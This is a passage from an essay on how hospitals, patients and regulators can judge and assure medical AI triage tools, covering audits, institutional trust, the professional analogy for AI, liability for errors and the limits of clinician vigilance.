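The manager cannot settle the question by reading documents. Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a report from a meeting convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, stress that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting. They cite an alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that came into use before any peer-reviewed evaluation. It missed many cases and raised many false alarms. A hospital therefore needs results from its own wards and must pay for training and monitoring as well as the licence.

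Sometimes the manager has no outside assurance to combine with those results. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) reports that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, which are often unregulated. A hospital that does this is both provider and deployer, and its staff are checking their employer's product.

The patient can usefully check the facts entered about him. If the nurse has typed that his pain began yesterday when it began an hour ago, he is the person most likely to notice, provided somebody reads the entry back to him. But he has no record of the tool's performance, so his evidence about its reliability has to come from other people, and he cannot realistically ask for it while on a trolley in the corridor.

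Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that the public are "subject to" AI rather than users of it. The usual models of trust assume that a person can judge a system, decide whether to take a risk, and act on that decision. Members of the public often cannot do any of these, because they lack the expertise and may not know that an AI is involved. They also cannot discipline a company by distrusting it, because they never chose its product.

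In their view, the public can trust AI only as an institution, meaning the whole system of rules and the people with the power to enforce them. They write, "It is not the public's responsibility to keep AI honest." Companies would have to document their systems for expert auditors, who would need an agreed vocabulary for turning technical results into judgements about fairness or safety. A record of past decisions, like case law, would help keep those judgements consistent. Regulators would also have to publicly remove harmful systems. Displaying a certificate helps only if a genuine audit backs it.

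That description fits the patient better than it fits some other people. Many people choose to use chatbots and can learn something from the chatbots' mistakes. But they cannot inspect a provider's records, and most are also subject to systems they never chose, such as those that screen loan applications.

### Does the public need evidence or an authority?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill agrees that institutions matter, but she argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the aim should be to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the rest, rather than simply to increase trust. She notes that people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings had too much trust.

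The 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that audit should give organisations a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence that helps them decide whom to trust. A system can do the first without doing the second. The lecture's example is the medical consent form, which may protect a hospital from liability when the patient signs it but which many patients cannot understand. The lecture suggests that a simpler, honest account of the treatment might earn more trust, even from patients whose doctors are already trustworthy.

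O'Neill expects the patient to judge more for himself than Knowles and Richards do. Knowles and Richards think that explaining an AI's workings to the public could reduce trust by implying that people must do the regulator's job. O'Neill argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a selection from her 2002 Reith Lectures, that well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry. She says people need claims they can trace to a source and check, rather than a flood of information.

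The two positions are easier to reconcile if the patient asks about the institution rather than the algorithm. He cannot assess an audit of a neural network, but he could understand a notice saying that a named outside body tested the tool on 5,000 patients, that it missed 3 of the 100 who were dangerously ill, and that he may ask for a nurse to assess him independently. The notice would give him something to act on, though he would still have to trust the figures.

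Knowles and Richards hope that organisations trying to earn public trust will become more trustworthy as a result. Under O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness, however, a company may find it cheaper to look trustworthy than to become so. A regulator that publicises a few dramatic bans could likewise reassure the public while missing most of the harmful systems. The theory also needs testing, since Knowles and Richards present no experiment on whether visible enforcement makes public trust more accurate.

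O'Neill's own evidence also has a weakness. She argues that something must be wrong with modern accountability because polls showed trust falling as audits and targets multiplied, but she considers polls a poor guide to where people place their trust, and other events could have caused the fall. Her argument about incentives is better. A hospital that must shorten its waiting list may treat the quickest cases before the most urgent, and a triage provider with a single accuracy target could similarly neglect infants.

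### Is an AI like a trusted professional?

Most patients never check their doctor's work, so one might expect them to trust an AI that performs as well in the same way. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models makes a related comparison, saying that people trust experienced senior professionals to use their judgement without rigid checklists, and that Anthropic wants Claude to be able to use its judgement like this too.

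In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object on behalf of the Integrity Institute that skill is only part of the reason for giving professionals discretion. A doctor can lose her licence or her job, and her patients can sue her, but a model faces none of these consequences. They write that the constitution "borrows the credibility of the professional while leaving behind the accountability". They also argue that language models merely predict text and so do not exercise judgement, but the point about accountability would apply equally to a model with excellent judgement.

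Punishing the model instead would achieve little. Bryson (2021) notes in *Two minute statement on just AI* that developers can easily design an artefact to ignore any penalty.

But its provider and deployer can bear the consequences. Sanctions against doctors deter carelessness, stop dangerous doctors from practising and compensate the injured. Similarly, a court can make an AI provider pay damages, and a regulator can withdraw a dangerous tool from every hospital at once. Wimmer and colleagues could accept much of this, since they describe a bad outcome as the product of a system that Anthropic built, trained and deployed. Like Ryan, they worry that people will call the outcome Claude's decision and forget the company's responsibility.

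The reply restores accountability only in part. A doctor who loses her licence suffers personally, while a large company may treat damages as a cost of doing business. An update can also put a different model behind the same name, whereas a licensed doctor changes little from one week to the next. Medical examinations were also designed for people. Someone who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly tell a baby's chart from an adult's, but an AI that can do the first may not be able to do the second. And a model may make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while different doctors make different mistakes.

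*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind and Google Research, concerns AI systems that pursue knowledge on their own and shape what people know. It points out that human experts owe their credibility partly to the institutions around them, such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and an AI would need equivalents.

Some of these concern the AI itself. It should show competence in a field before wide deployment, for instance in tests that experts supervise. It should be honest about the limits of its knowledge. It should also make claims that others could prove wrong, and state what would change its conclusion. A triage tool could report that it ranked a child as non-urgent because of a temperature of 37.2°C and would change the ranking above 38.5°C. The nurse could then take the temperature again. If the report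 reflected how the tool reached its ranking, she could check part of what she previously had to accept on the provider's word. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models often describe their own reasoning inaccurately.

Other requirements fall on society. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide what level of error is unacceptable when an AI works alone in medicine or law, and they call for ways to correct errors and obtain redress. All eight authors work for a company that builds such systems, and they deserve credit for not leaving those thresholds to developers. But most of the institutions their proposals need do not exist yet. Until they do, a good score on a medical examination is a weaker reason to trust an AI than to trust a doctor.

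### Who answers for an error?

Suppose the tool ranks a feverish infant too low and the child comes to harm. It is reasonable to hold responsible those who had the power to prevent the harm. A provider or hospital that knew of the weakness and didn't disclose it should therefore be held responsible. The nurse shares the responsibility if the hospital told her to check every infant and gave her time to do so, but she skipped the check. If the hospital told her to check but left her alone with eleven waiting patients, it bears most of the responsibility.

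If nobody could reasonably have known of the fault, nobody may deserve blame, but the family still needs compensation. The provider and hospital are far better able than the nurse to insure against such losses. The patient and his family should not lose their claim because they failed to question a tool they knew nothing about.

The law may divide responsibility differently. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, regulation and liability are still based on the assumption that a human supervises medical AI. Patient Safety Learning reports that an article in *JAMA Health Forum* predicted that liability would depend on whom society considers at fault. Christopher Myers, who co-wrote the article, warns in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that AI assistance could place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians.

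Toro-Tobon and his co-authors give an example of that burden. A doctor examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The tool's provider leaves her to resolve the disagreement. If she follows the tool, she may put the patient through a needless biopsy. If she overrules it, she must document and defend her decision, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right.

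### Should safety depend on the user's vigilance?

Assurance can make users less careful, as the experiment with certified and uncertified AI systems suggested. In the example at the start, a nurse who checked only five of her twenty suggestions because the tool was certified would lose more evidence than the certificate provided. If she found no errors in those five, she could put the chance that the tool was good at just 83%, compared with 87% if she had checked all twenty suggestions from an uncertified tool and found no errors.

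Asking the nurse for more vigilance is unlikely to make up for giving her less assurance, because people are poor at watching for rare events. AHRQ, a US government health agency, warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant if an AI rarely errs, and so miss its few errors. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, likewise caution against relying on human vigilance to keep medical AI safe. Checking also competes with other work. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, a paper on AI that writes clinical notes, suggests that clinicians have only a limited "verification budget". Checking 300 suggestions a month at five minutes each would take the nurse 25 hours, and with a good tool she would have only about three errors to find.

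Vigilance can even add errors. Suppose a nurse corrects 40% of the tool's wrong suggestions but wrongly overrules 2% of its right ones. If a bad tool makes 100 errors per 1,000 patients on its own, her checking reduces the total to about 78. If a good tool makes 10, her checking raises the total to about 26, which leaves patients worse off if all errors are equally serious.

An essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 draws a similar conclusion about doctors, arguing that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding people to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse (Physicians Practice, 2026). The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians maintain that AI must stay in a supportive role. Advisory Board (2026), which describes both positions, names a venture capitalist and the head of a health company among the essay's four authors,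 so some of them may profit from autonomous medical AI. The essay's argument also applies only where AI is consistently better, so a tool that is better on average but worse on infants still needs somebody to check it on infants.

The objection about vigilance is therefore a reason to design assurance better, while the objection about shifting the burden is a reason not to make one nurse the main safeguard. The hospital could give her the smaller, manageable task of thoroughly checking twenty suggestions after each update, which would take 100 minutes. A tool that had become bad would have an 88% chance of making at least one error in those twenty cases. A good tool would have an 18% chance, so a single error should lead to more checks, not an immediate ban. Checking twenty cases would not catch every mistake, and patients who might be in danger would still need an independent assessment.

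*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes a similar short-term proposal by a scholar named Price. He wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited roles in overseeing AI, backed by training and continuing monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators to assess AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision, which matters most where clinicians are scarce.

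Hospitals can also use the AI to check staff's work. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study of AI safety in healthcare, participants preferred tools that would check their work to tools they would have to watch. The nurse could rank each patient herself, and the tool could alert her only when it detected a serious risk she had missed. Even then, the hospital would have to limit false alarms. One clinician in the study said of AI in triage, "if it clutters my 'hot list' with junk then I don't want it".
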